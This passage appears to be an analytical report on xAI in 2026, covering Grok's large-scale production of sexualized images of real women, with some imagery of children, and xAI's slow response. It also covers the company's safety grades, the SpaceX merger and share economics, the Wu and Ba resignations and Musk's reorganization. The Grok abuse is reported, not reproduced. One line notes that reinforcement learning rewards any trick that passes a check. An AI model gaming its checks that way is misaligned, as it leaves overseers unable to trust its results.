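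Two other counts support the order of magnitude. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. CCDH's figure for women was just under 2 million over a slightly longer period. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) analysed another 20,000 images, from 25 December to 1 January, and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing. Google's Gemini model judged that 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger. That share is higher than CCDH's 0.5% partly because it includes non-sexual images.

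These counts cover what Grok made on X. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse images, found that people had also used the separate Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

On 9 January 2026, X restricted Grok's image-editing feature to paying users, which reduced the number of people who could abuse it but did not change what it could do. On 14 January, X announced technical blocks on editing real people into revealing clothing. According to Futurism (2026), X and xAI also promised to stop users from generating images of real people in underwear or bikinis where such images are illegal. The Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images after that date. In July 2025, xAI had silenced Grok within a day of the first posts. This time X took eleven days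 to limit the feature and sixteen to announce technical blocks, although it could have switched the feature off.

More governments reacted than in July. By early January, France, Britain, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were investigating, according to TechSpot (2026). The New York Times reported later that month that the United States was too, and on 4 February a US House committee included the article in the record of a hearing. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI days earlier, inherited the inquiries.

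### Outside grades

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute regularly compares AI companies' safety practices. Independent experts grade each company, and the institute averages their scores on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 and an F 0. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave xAI 1.23 points, a D, in July 2025. xAI ranked fourth of seven companies, behind Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but ahead of Meta. In December it ranked fourth of eight (Fortune, 2025).

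xAI's latest safety grade is an F, from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July 2026. The index gave xAI 0.65 points and ranked it seventh of nine companies, above only DeepSeek and Mistral. The highest grade was Anthropic's C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) emphasizes that the largest labs had weakened their commitments while their models grew stronger. xAI's decline was still steeper than theirs.

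xAI's written framework earned a D, the fifth-best mark among the nine companies. xAI and Mistral were the only companies to receive an F for current harms, which covers what a company's products do to people now. The reviewers criticized xAI's framework because it didn't tie a breached threshold to a decision about release, and the Grok Code Fast 1 episode supports this criticism. They also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

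The index covers evidence collected until 3 June 2026, more than two months after the last of Musk's co-founders left, so the F cannot be read as a judgment of the company Wu and Ba worked for. The two D grades from 2025 are closer to such a judgment, although the experts gave both before the image scandal. xAI (2026) revised its framework again on 30 June, too late for the reviewers to consider. The new version gives more weight to jailbreaks and defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

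## The SpaceX merger and the founders' shares

SpaceX acquired xAI, including X, as a wholly owned subsidiary on 2 February 2026, a week before Wu resigned. The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). KSL's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* notes that it was the largest takeover on record, ahead of Vodafone's $203 billion purchase of Mannesmann in 2000.

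Musk controlled both companies, so no independent buyer and seller bargained over these figures. The price for xAI had some outside support, because the deal valued each share at $75.46, the price investors had paid in the company's latest funding round, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX's own price had risen to just under $527 a share, from $421 in a share sale planned in December, according to The Decoder.

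### Orbit or cash

Musk said the purpose of the merger was to build data centres in space. In a memo that Scientific American quotes, he wrote that AI depends on data centres on Earth that need "immense amounts of power and cooling". He proposed an orbital data centre of up to a million satellites. In a suitable orbit, solar panels get almost constant sunlight. Cooling is harder because there is no air or water to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate all of it into space. SpaceX would launch the computers and xAI would use them, though the two companies could have arranged that with an ordinary contract.

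The plan was also a long way off. In March, SpaceX granted Musk shares that vest only if, among other conditions, the company completes data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. At the end of that month, SpaceX judged for accounting purposes that it would probably not reach this target. Because the target is so large, that judgement is weak evidence about smaller orbital projects. But the company's energy purchases that spring were for data centres on the ground: an $805 million turbine order in March and an April deal to buy about $2 billion of mobile gas turbines.

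Sceptics thought xAI needed the money. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt, well-funded rivals and little revenue compared with SpaceX. SpaceX's later accounts support this view, though they combine xAI with X and so do not show xAI's losses separately.

| 2025, in billions of dollars | xAI and X | Starlink and related services | Rockets and spacecraft |
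|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.2 | 11.4 | 4.1 |
| Operating profit or loss | −6.4 | 4.4 | −0.7 |
| Capital spending | 12.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Approximate cash flow | −14.5 | 3.0 | −3.2 |

The last row is a rough calculation that takes the operating result, adds back costs that used no cash that year (mainly depreciation and pay in shares) and subtracts capital spending. For xAI and X, that gives −6.36 + 3.57 + 1.06 − 12.73, or about −$14.5 billion, so they were using around $1.2 billion a month before interest. Their operating loss had been $1.6 billion in 2024, and most of the increase came from research and development spending, which rose from $1.2 billion to $5.1 billion.

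By the same measure, the rest of SpaceX roughly broke even, so its operations could not have paid xAI's bills. But SpaceX could raise money on better terms. In March 2026 it took out a $20 billion loan and used it to pay off the older debts of xAI and X, including xAI notes that carried 12.5% interest. SpaceX paid a penalty of almost $1.2 billion for settling these debts early, which would make sense only if the cheaper borrowing was worth a great deal. xAI's need for cash better explains why Musk merged the companies in February than a desire for data centres in orbit, though he may well want those too.

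### What 1% of xAI became

The merger converted each xAI share into 0.1433 of a SpaceX share. The deal valued an xAI share at $75.46, which implies a price of just under $527 for a SpaceX share. In May SpaceX split each of its shares into five, so each old xAI share then equaled 0.7165 SpaceX shares.

Suppose a founder owned 1% of xAI, a round number chosen for illustration. The stake was worth $2.5 billion at the merger and became 0.2% of a company worth $1.25 trillion. SpaceX went public in June at $135 a share, or about $1.77 trillion in total. If SpaceX had issued no new shares in between, 0.2% would have been worth about $3.5 billion. It did issue some, so counting the founder's shares gives a slightly lower figure:

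- $2.5 billion ÷ $75.46 ≈ 33.1 million xAI shares
- 33.1 million × 0.7165 ≈ 23.7 million SpaceX shares
- 23.7 million × $135 ≈ $3.2 billion

Most of this wealth existed before the merger. Investors in xAI's Series B round paid $11.97 a share in 2024, so the price had risen more than sixfold by the time SpaceX matched the share price of the latest round. The merger mainly made the shares easier to sell.

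### The cost of leaving in February

Employees usually earn their shares over several years, a process called vesting, and lose the unvested part if they leave. The merger did not speed up employees' vesting. xAI's stock options and restricted shares became their SpaceX equivalents with the same vesting dates, although warrants that xAI had issued to customers vested immediately.

SpaceX says restricted shares usually vest 25% after the first year and the rest monthly, apparently over four years in total. A founder whose schedule began when xAI was incorporated in March 2023 would have earned 35 of 48 months' shares by early February 2026, or 73%. A founder whose schedule began at the public launch in July 2023 would have earned about 63%. The founder with 1% would have given up shares worth between $0.7 billion and $0.9 billion by leaving, and kept at least $1.5 billion. Each extra month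 at the company would have earned that founder about $50 million in shares at the merger price.

The founders may have negotiated other terms, but there is some evidence that early staff had shares they could lose. The group cancelled 42 million restricted shares during 2025, and another 34 million were still unvested at the end of the year. At the merger price, adjusted for the later split, the cancelled shares were worth about $4.4 billion and the unvested shares about $3.6 billion. Nearly all of them were worth almost nothing when the company granted them, which suggests that they dated from xAI's first months. SpaceX does not name the holders or explain the cancellations, but companies commonly cancel such shares when someone leaves before they vest, and both Szegedy and Babuschkin left that year.

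Holders kept their vested shares and did not have to wait for the stock-market listing to sell them. Eligible staff could choose $75.46 in cash for each vested share, although press reports called the merger a share swap. SpaceX paid $2.9 billion in cash under the merger, and the sellers included current and former xAI employees. If two founders had each owned 1% and sold all their vested shares, they would have used up that whole amount. Unless the founders' stakes were much smaller than that, most of them must have kept a large part in SpaceX stock.

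Those who kept their stock then faced a lock-up, a period after a listing during which existing shareholders may not sell. It usually lasts 180 days and is meant to reassure new investors that insiders will not sell at once. Fortune (2026) reported that about 95% of SpaceX's shares were under some form of restriction. For most holders other than Musk, the releases ran as follows:

- 20% after the first earnings report, in August
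- 7% on each of five dates between 70 and 135 days after the listing
- 28% after the third-quarter results
- the remaining 17% or so after 180 days, around 8 December 2026 by the reckoning of 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Is Up 49% Since Its IPO* (2026)

Another 10% would have been released in August if the share price had stayed at least 30% above the listing price for long enough. It evidently had not, since just over 900 million shares were released, which matches the basic 20%.

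The standard lock-up applied to existing shareholders whether or not they still worked for the company, so resigning in February did not delay a founder's first chance to sell on the market. By August much of the gain from the listing had gone. The shares closed at $108.27 on the day before the first release, their lowest close until then, according to Towfighi's report for CNN. They recovered to $114.92 on the day of the release, according to KIRO 7. At that price, all the SpaceX shares received for 1% of xAI were worth $2.7 billion, only 9% more than the cash offer in February.

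A founder who left in February therefore lost only their unvested shares. Those shares could have been worth a great deal of money, but the founder would also have lost them by leaving in January, before the merger.

### Whether the merger prompted the exits

Some founders might well have left after the merger whatever else was happening at xAI. Someone with a fortune in private shares may stay because the shares are hard to sell and could still lose their value. The merger reduced both worries by offering cash immediately, exchanging a stake in a loss-making AI company for one in a much broader business, and making a public listing likely within months. Someone who already has more than a billion dollars may not put up with long hours and an unpredictable boss for another $50 million a month.

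The merger changed the founders' jobs too. They worked in one of three divisions of a company that also built rockets and sold internet access, and their research had to fit its plans and its coming share sale. Researchers who like starting things often leave at this stage, and these founders could now easily raise money for their own companies.

The merger may have contributed to the departures, since all seven remaining co-founders left within two months of it. But Musk reorganized xAI in the same weeks, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone how much was due to the merger and how much to his changes.

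Founders had also been willing to leave without a merger. Kosic, Szegedy and Babuschkin left before anyone could exchange xAI stock for SpaceX stock, and Yang stepped back because of illness. xAI had already become part of a larger group once, when it bought X in March 2025, and at most one founder left in the two months after that deal. It came with no comparable cash offer and no prospect of a listing, so if the SpaceX merger did prompt exits, the money probably mattered more than the size of the new company.

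No founder has given money as a reason for leaving. This is weak evidence against a financial motive, since few people would mention money in a public farewell, but it leaves only timing and incentives to suggest one. Founders with unvested shares also had a financial incentive to stay. The merger probably made leaving easier for founders who already wanted to go, but it does little to explain why they wanted to.

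## Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba resign, 9 and 10 February 2026

Late on Monday 9 February 2026, California time, Tony Wu announced on X that he had resigned from xAI. In the late afternoon or early evening of the next day, Jimmy Ba posted that it was his last day. LatestLY's *xAI Exodus* (2026) reports that the announcements came within 24 hours of each other.

Some outlets date the posts a day later. Business Chief's *Elon Musk's xAI* dates Ba's post 11 February, and copies of the posts on news sites are dated 10 February for Wu and 11 February for Ba. Those dates are probably in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is eight hours ahead of California in winter, so anything posted there after 4 p.m. gets the next day's date. Dataconomy (2026) reports that Wu posted on Monday night, directly above a copy of his post dated Tuesday. The Information wrote "early Tuesday", which is also correct in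 New York time if Wu posted after 9 p.m. in California.

Two publication times narrow the range. LatestLY's *Yuhuai 'Tony' Wu, Co-Founder of xAI, Resigns and Thanks Elon Musk* (2026) appeared at 3:37 p.m. Indian time on 10 February, when it was 2:07 a.m. in California, so Wu had posted by then. One copy of Reuters' *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026) carries the time 8:26 p.m. on 10 February, without a time zone, and covers both men. These times are estimates that fit all the reports:

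| | California | New York | UTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's post | Monday 9 February, 9 p.m. to midnight | Tuesday 10 February, midnight to 3 a.m. | Tuesday 10 February, 5 to 8 a.m. |
| Ba's post | Tuesday 10 February, 4 to 8:26 p.m. | Tuesday 10 February, 7 to 11:26 p.m. | Wednesday 11 February, midnight to 4:26 a.m. |

### The farewell posts

Wu thanked Musk and wrote fondly of "the family we became" and "all those battles we have fought together". He only hinted at his plans, writing that it was time for his "next chapter" and that a small team equipped with AI could "move mountains and redefine what's possible", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *xAI Co-Founder Tony Yuhuai Wu Reportedly Buys ₹670 Crore California Mansion* (2026).

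Ba offered Musk "enormous thanks" and called his colleagues "the real treasures at this place". He described xAI's mission as pushing humanity "up the Kardashev tech tree". The Kardashev scale ranks civilizations by how much energy they use, and a tech tree is a chart in strategy games where each invention unlocks others. Ba forecast that AI would soon begin improving itself. He wanted to "recalibrate my gradient on the big picture", a machine-learning joke about rethinking his direction. A gradient is the slope that a training procedure follows as it adjusts a model.

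Reuters noted that neither man gave a reason for leaving or named a next job. Ba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about a Financial Times report that his exit followed tensions over demands for better models.

The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) took Wu's thanks to Musk as a sign that Wu was probably not leaving over the sexualized images Grok had produced that winter. But the thanks are weak evidence, since people who leave Musk's companies rarely criticize him. Wu and Ba may also have held a lot of SpaceX stock, and a public complaint a few months before the listing could have cost them money.

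The two resignations may also be connected. Ba supervised Wu's doctorate in machine learning at the University of Toronto, which Wu completed in 2021, and both joined xAI at the start. They could have discussed leaving, or one decision could have prompted the other, though neither has said so. If the resignations were connected, two within a day are less striking than if the men had decided separately.

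### Wu and the reasoning team

Wu was born in Hangzhou, moved to Canada during high school and studied mathematics at the University of New Brunswick. He then spent most of his career working on machine reasoning. *杭州95后小伙，5亿买走硅谷城堡* (鹭羽, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, lists among his earlier projects Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, and AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that solves olympiad geometry problems.

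Another of them, STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), is the best introduction to what a reasoning team does. Wu published it in 2022 with Eric Zelikman, Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman. Many questions have known answers, but far fewer have the working written out for a model to train on, so STaR has the model produce the working itself.

1. The researchers show a language model a few worked solutions and then give it thousands of questions. For each one it writes out its reasoning and an answer.
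2. A program checks the answers and keeps only the solutions that reached the right one.
3. On the questions it got wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer as a hint. The program keeps the solutions that now work and removes the hint.
4. The researchers train the original model on everything the program kept.
5. The newly trained model attempts the whole set of questions again, and the cycle repeats until its scores stop rising.

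The team tested STaR on multiple-choice questions about common sense, using a model with 6 billion adjustable numbers. The model scored 60% when trained on the answers alone and 72.5% with STaR, almost level with the 73% of a model about 30 times larger that had trained only on answers. An obvious weakness of the method is that each question had five options, so a model that reasoned badly and then guessed would still be right one time in five, and the program would keep the bad reasoning as an example to learn from.

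Reinforcement learning, which xAI used for Grok 3 and Grok 4, is a close relative of this cycle. STaR in effect gives a correct solution a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0, then trains only on the solutions that earned a 1. A common form of reinforcement learning also learns from the failures, by subtracting the average reward for the question. Suppose a model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts, for an average reward of 0.25:

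- each correct attempt gets a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and training makes it more likely
- each wrong attempt gets a weight of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and training makes it less likely

The model also changes after every small batch of problems, while in STaR it changes only after going through the whole set. xAI did not give the formula it used in its launch announcements, so the details may have differed for Grok.

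The same arithmetic explains much of the work of leading such a team. If all 16 attempts succeed, or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The team therefore needs problems that the model can solve only some of the time, and harder ones as the model improves. It also needs a reliable way to check each answer, because training will reinforce any trick that passes the check.

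Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing power for each piece of feedback. Pre-training scores the model on every token, but in reinforcement learning the model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and get a single score at the end.

xAI applied this training on top of Grok 3's pre-training and then greatly expanded it for Grok 4. The company said that new infrastructure and algorithms had made the training six times as efficient.

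鹭羽 presents Grok 3's ability to backtrack and check its own work as Wu's years of research turned into a product. That is a fair account of where the ideas came from, but OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, five months before Grok 3. Wu had helped develop this kind of training early on, but at xAI he was working to catch up with OpenAI.

### Ba's two inventions and his job

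Adam, Ba's optimization procedure, addresses a basic difficulty in training. For each adjustable number in a model, the computer calculates a slope g, which is how quickly the penalty would rise if that number increased slightly. The simplest procedure moves every number against its slope by the same fixed multiple of that slope. Numbers with steep slopes then overshoot, while those with shallow slopes hardly move.

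With the usual settings, each step updates Adam's two running averages, m for the slope and v for its square, like this:

- m becomes 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g
- v becomes 0.999 × v + 0.001 × g²

Adam then moves the number by −α × m ÷ √v, where α is a small step size such as 0.001. (The full version also corrects for the averages starting at zero and adds a tiny constant so that it never divides by zero.)

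If a slope stays at 100, m and √v both settle at 100, and the number moves by α at each step. If it stays at 0.01, both settle at 0.01 and the number still moves by α, because the size of the slope cancels out. But if the slope flips between +1 and −1, m stays within about 0.05 of zero while √v is close to 1, so the number moves by only about 5% of α. Adam therefore takes full steps when the slope keeps the same sign and very small ones when the sign keeps changing. This makes it practical to train billions of numbers without choosing a step size for each.

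Ba's other well-known invention is layer normalization, which he published in 2016 with Jamie Ryan Kiros and Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer he had studied under. A neural network passes its signals through many layers. If each layer makes them slightly larger or slightly smaller, they end up enormous or close to zero. Layer normalization rescales the signals at each layer by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are.

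For example, four signals of 2, 4, 6 and 8 have an average of 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Signals of 200, 400, 600 and 800 become the same four numbers. The network then applies a scale and a shift that it learns in training, so it can still make some signals stronger than others.

Christian Szegedy, who later co-founded xAI with Ba, co-developed an earlier method called batch normalization. It calculates averages across a batch of examples, which is awkward for text because sentences vary in length and a chatbot may be answering only one person. Ba's version, layer normalization, calculates them from a single example. Most large language models use layer normalization or a simpler variant of it.

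At xAI, Ba's job was much broader than this research. He reported to Musk and oversaw research, safety and the enterprise business, which sells Grok to other companies. Research and enterprise gave him reasons to release models quickly, while safety could require him to delay them. Combining these roles can work, because it gives the person responsible for safety authority over the researchers. But it also means that nobody below Musk is independent enough to object to a release when that executive is behind schedule. xAI's published safety framework named no one with the power to stop a release, so it is not clear whether Ba could have done so.

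### How both jobs had shrunk

Business Insider reported that both men had lost responsibilities before they left. It reported that Guodong Zhang, the co-founder in charge of Grok Imagine, had taken over post-training, the stage that includes most of the work on reasoning, and that the company had divided up Ba's duties. It also reported that xAI closed Wu's Slack account shortly before he posted his farewell.

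Musk had promoted Wu only in 2025, along with Zhang, The Information reported. Zhang announced his own departure on 12 March, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

The closed Slack account is the weakest sign that Musk forced Wu out. Companies often cut off access as soon as someone resigns, especially someone who knows how their models work, and xAI had already sued one former engineer over trade secrets. The timing shows only that xAI knew Wu was leaving before the public did, which would be true whether he resigned or Musk dismissed him.

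The lost duties are more telling, although they too have an innocent explanation. An executive who has privately decided to leave will normally hand over their work first, which looks the same as a demotion from outside the company. The reassignment was a handover if Wu and Ba had already given notice, but otherwise it may have been why they left. Neither they nor xAI has said which came first.

Wu wrote that he had "resigned". Ba wrote only that it was his last day, though his wish to rethink his direction suggests that he chose to leave. Musk said soon afterwards that a reorganization had "required parting ways with some people", without identifying them (Oreskovic, *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus*, 2026).

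The Information suggested that Musk had driven them out. It wrote that when he concentrates on a problem, he tends to fire people or make them miserable enough to quit, and that this seemed to have happened again. Its reporter had written the week before about Musk's dissatisfaction with progress on Grok, and expected more senior staff to leave. More did, which adds some weight to the reporter's view of the company.

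Wu and Ba probably lost standing with Musk before they resigned. Both were senior people whose jobs were shrinking, and they left within a day of each other while Musk was unhappy with the product they worked on. A planned handover could explain one of the resignations, but planned handovers for both would be more of a coincidence. There is no good evidence that Musk dismissed either man outright, and he may not have needed to, since a founder who has lost control of his own research area has little reason to stay.

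### After xAI

Wu's remark about small teams sounded like the announcement of a start-up, but according to 鹭羽, there was still no news of one by mid-August 2026. He may still have been planning one, since new AI companies often work in private for a long time. Babuschkin took eight months to incorporate River AI after leaving xAI.

News reports in August named Wu as the buyer of a 12-acre estate in Hillsborough, south of San Francisco. It sold for $70 million on 6 August, then northern California's most expensive home sale of the year. Free Press Journal notes that Wu has not confirmed the reports. The purchase was made through a company registered in July, and the evidence linking it to him is circumstantial. The lawyer who manages the company had moved Wu's previous home, which cost $12 million, into a family trust a week before the sale. The buyer's agent had also handled Wu's purchase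 of that home in 2025.

If Wu did buy the estate, the price is weak evidence of how much of xAI he owned. At the merger price of $75.46 a share, about 930,000 xAI shares, less than 0.03% of the company, would have covered the purchase before tax. He has not disclosed his holding. The purchase would at least confirm that he could afford to leave without another job.

In his farewell, Ba mentioned no plan beyond staying "close as a friend of the team", and it is unclear what he has done since. If he had joined a rival, that would have supported the idea that he left xAI for better research conditions. Work on a safety project would have suggested that Grok's failures troubled him. Neither is known to have happened, so the best evidence about his reasons comes from his last weeks at the company.

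## Musk's reorganization and the engineers who left the same week

On the night Jimmy Ba resigned, Musk said at a company-wide meeting that xAI had outgrown its old structure. The next day he publicly gave the same explanation for the recent departures. By then several engineers had also announced they were leaving, some for reasons unrelated to a reorganization.

### The staff meeting of 10 February

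News reports differ on the day of the meeting. Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) gives Wednesday 11 February, and Oreskovic follows Bloomberg. Briefly's *Elon Musk holds xAI all-hands meeting after a wave of staff departures*, an extract from a Business Insider report, gives Tuesday night, shortly after Ba's announcement. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk Unveils xAI Overhaul, Lunar AI Ambitions* also gives Tuesday night.

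The meeting almost certainly took place on Tuesday. According to the Business Insider extract, the new structure was still unclear, so the reporter was evidently writing before Musk released a 45-minute recording of the meeting on X. Bloomberg's report, which drew on that recording, appeared at 2:33 p.m. California time on Wednesday. The outlets that dated the meeting to Wednesday probably used the recording's release date.

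Musk did not directly address the resignations of Tony Wu and Ba at the meeting. He thanked the people who had left, but said xAI did not need them for its future. The Deep Dive's *xAI Confirms Layoffs During Reorganization as Half of Founding Team Departs* quotes his explanation that xAI had "reached a certain scale" and that some people are "better suited for the early stages of a company" than for later ones.

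Musk was more direct in a post on X on Wednesday, which Gairola (2026) reproduces in *Elon Musk Addresses xAI Exodus, Announces Reorganization*. He wrote that xAI had reorganized "a few days ago" to execute faster, because a fast-growing company has to change its structure "just like any living organism". The reorganization had "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". He added that xAI was "hiring aggressively".

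Much of the meeting was a sales pitch. Nikita Bier, the head of product at X, said the social network's subscriptions had just passed $1 billion in annual revenue. Executives promised AI researchers a training cluster equal to a million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Musk described a factory on the moon that would build AI satellites and launch them with an electromagnetic catapult. He also warned recruits that xAI was "not an easy place to work". Potential investors were an obvious audience too, because a stock-market listing was planned for that year, and they would find a planned reorganization more reassuring than a series of unexpected resignations.

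### The four groups

Musk divided xAI's main work among four groups. The Deep Dive names their leaders:

| Group | Leader | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Aman Madaan | The chatbot and its voice version |
| Coding | Manuel Kroiss | Coding models, and the infrastructure for machine learning |
| Imagine | Guodong Zhang | Images and video |
| Macrohard | Toby Pohlen | AI agents that automate the work of a company |

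Kroiss, Zhang and Pohlen were founders, so Musk was not clearing out the whole founding team. The Information noted in an organization chart dated 27 February that Zhang and Pohlen had taken on bigger roles.

Three of the four groups were each responsible for a product people could already use, and the fourth, Macrohard, was meant to become one. Wu's reasoning team and the research Ba oversaw had each served several products. A better way of training a model to reason, for example, can improve a chatbot, a coding tool and an office agent. None of the new groups was devoted to reasoning, general research or safety. Staff could still do that work inside the product groups, but the new structure had no obvious place for an executive whose main job was reasoning or research.

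Organizing by product means that if the coding tool needs a different kind of training, its leader can order it without first persuading the head of a separate research team. But each leader has reason to favour work that will soon improve their own product, so slower research that would help all four may have nobody to defend it.

Some staff worked outside the four groups. Diego Pasini, whom The Information described as a young Musk protégé, led the AI tutors, who write and grade material for training, and Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia. Anthony Armstrong, xAI's finance chief, now reported to SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen.

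Coding was Musk's priority at the meeting. He predicted that Grok Code would be "state of the art" within two to three months, or by about mid-May at the latest. He said that perhaps by the end of 2026 people would no longer bother to write code, because an AI would create "the binary directly". Programmers normally write in a language people can read, and another program translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer runs. Skipping the readable version might save a step, but it would make an AI's work much harder for people to check.

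Pohlen said Macrohard should be able to do anything a computer can do, and that AI should one day design entire rocket engines. Such abilities would have made Macrohard useful to xAI's new owner as well as to customers.

### The case for reorganizing

The best argument for Musk's account is how fast xAI had grown. It had about 100 employees when Kyle Kosic left in 2024 and more than 1,000 by February 2026. A group of n people contains n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs who might have to coordinate their work:

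- 100 people make 4,950 pairs
- 1,000 people make 499,500 pairs
- 1,000 people in four equal groups make 124,500 pairs within the groups

Ten times the staff therefore means about a hundred times as many possible conversations. Dividing the company into four equal groups removes three-quarters of them, as long as the leaders settle issues between groups. xAI's groups may not have been equal, and most pairs of employees never need to talk. But a company where researchers can take any problem straight to the owner will run into trouble as it grows from 100 people to 1,000. Executives who left in 2025 had complained that xAI lacked a formal chain of command, so Musk was addressing a weakness that some of his critics had also seen.

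People can lose their jobs in such a change even if no one has performed badly. Someone who excels at building a system alone in a week may manage 100 engineers poorly, or may hate the job. Two teams that did similar work may also need only one leader after they merge.

Musk's second argument to staff was that a company moving faster than everyone else in a technology will end up leading it. He said that what matters is "velocity and acceleration". On this view, a lab's current rank matters less than how quickly it is improving. For example, if xAI is six months behind a rival that progresses at a constant speed, and xAI moves 1.5 times as fast, it catches up after 12 months. If xAI starts at the rival's speed and its speed rises each month by 10% of the rival's, it catches up after about 11.

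Reorganizing also disrupts work. In the same example, if xAI made no progress for two months while new leaders learned their jobs, the gap would grow to eight months. At a speed of 1.5, xAI would then need another 16 months to catch up, for a total of 18. To catch up within the original 12 months, it would have to reach a speed of 1.8. Reorganizing is therefore worthwhile only if the added speed more than makes up for the disruption, and losing experienced people adds to that disruption.

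The argument also requires xAI to have been improving its technology faster than other labs. Musk told employees that it was, but the figures reported from the meeting do not establish this. Executives said that Imagine was producing about 50 million videos a day and had made more than 6 billion images in 30 days. Those figures measure how much people used the tool.

### Which exits were dismissals

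Musk said the reorganization required parting ways with "some people," but he never said how many he had dismissed or who they were. Gairola and Curry (2026), in *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger*, both point this out. Musk's statement would be true whether he had dismissed two employees or 50, and whether or not Wu and Ba were among them.

Some outlets read more into the post than Musk had written. The Deep Dive reported that he had confirmed layoffs. heise online took him to mean that the departures were "by no means voluntary", though it left open whether his account was accurate and noted that it came at a convenient time for SpaceX's listing plans. Musk had let readers think he had removed everyone who left, but he had not said so.

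The reorganization probably began before Wu and Ba left, although Musk may have settled parts of the four-group plan only after he knew that both men were going. On 11 February he dated the reorganization to "a few days ago", which could place its start before Wu's announcement on the night of the 9th. Briefly's summary also places role changes before the exits, and both founders had reportedly lost duties by the time they left. Bloomberg, however, described the restructuring as following their exits, in which case it could not have caused them.

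### Counting the engineers

The number of reported departures rose over the week. On the morning of 11 February, Nolan counted two founders and at least six other researchers who had left in the previous few weeks. NBC News' *Musk addresses wave of departures from xAI* counted at least seven employees in addition to the founders Wu and Ba. The Deep Dive reported at least ten engineers. By the end of the week, the published count was at least eleven engineers plus the two founders.

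The counts differed partly because more people announced their exits as the week went on, and partly because news outlets counted differently. NBC News included everyone who had posted about leaving since the start of the year. The Deep Dive counted announcements from the past week, and noted that some of those people had left weeks earlier. These totals relied on public posts, so they would miss anyone who left without posting. xAI did not answer when NBC News asked it to verify that the people behind the accounts had worked there.

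Eleven people are about 1.1% of a staff of 1,000. If they all left in one week and departures continued at that rate, the company would lose 572 people in a year, more than half its staff. If they left over the first six weeks of 2026, the yearly figure would be about 95, or just under 10%, which would not be remarkable. The lower estimate is closer to the truth, because some of them had left weeks before they announced it.

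Even so, xAI lost a larger share of its model builders than of its staff as a whole, because the 1,000 employees included people who did not build models. Fortune later described those who left as about a dozen senior engineers. When a senior engineer leaves, the company also loses unwritten knowledge, such as why an earlier training run failed.

### What the engineers said

Vahid Kazemi, who had worked on multimodal models at xAI, gave the fullest explanation. He told NBC News that he worked around 12 hours a day and that the company took "all your time, including the holidays and the weekends". He was at xAI only briefly, but his complaint is credible because Greg Yang and the company's former finance chief, Mike Liberatore, had also described very heavy workloads there.

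In his post announcing his departure, he also wrote that all AI labs were "building the exact same thing, and it's boring". Reorganizing xAI for speed would not have answered this objection, because he was complaining about what the labs were building.

Kazemi offered a third reason, mainly to explain why other people had left. He thought the SpaceX merger had made employees realize that xAI would not grow as they had hoped, because a small AI lab can grow much faster than "a trillion-dollar space company". xAI's shares had risen more than sixfold between the Series B round in 2024 and the merger. For them to rise that much again, the combined company's value would have to go from $1.25 trillion to almost $8 trillion, even if it issued no new shares. An engineer who hoped for another sixfold gain had a better chance of it at a start-up, but with a much higher risk of ending up with nothing.

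Kazemi resigned a week before the companies announced the merger, and he had expected xAI to merge with Tesla instead, so he is a poor example of someone the merger drove away. His post on Tuesday 10 February made him part of that week's news, but he had left about two weeks earlier.

Shayan Salehian sounded much happier. He had spent more than seven years at Musk's companies, moving from Twitter to X and then to xAI, where he worked on product infrastructure. He left to start "something new", and credited Musk with teaching him "obsessive attention to detail" and "maniacal urgency". A founder looking for investors or staff has good reason to write a post like this, whatever he thinks of his old job. Hang Gao, who had worked on Grok Imagine, also announced an exit, although Imagine kept its own group after the reorganization.

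Other engineers also left to start companies. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that several used money from the SpaceX merger to do so, and that one of the companies is an AI infrastructure business called Nuraline. At the merger's cash price of $75.46 a share, a hypothetical engineer with 20,000 vested shares could have received about $1.5 million before tax. That is enough to live on for years, or to pay a few people while looking for investors.

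At least three of the engineers were starting a company together, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Newser's *Musk Responds to a Mass Exodus at xAI* (2026). TechCrunch thought that this might reflect "deeper tensions" and that Musk was trying to control the story. Colleagues sometimes leave as a group because they have lost faith in their employer, and sometimes because they work well together and have just come into money.

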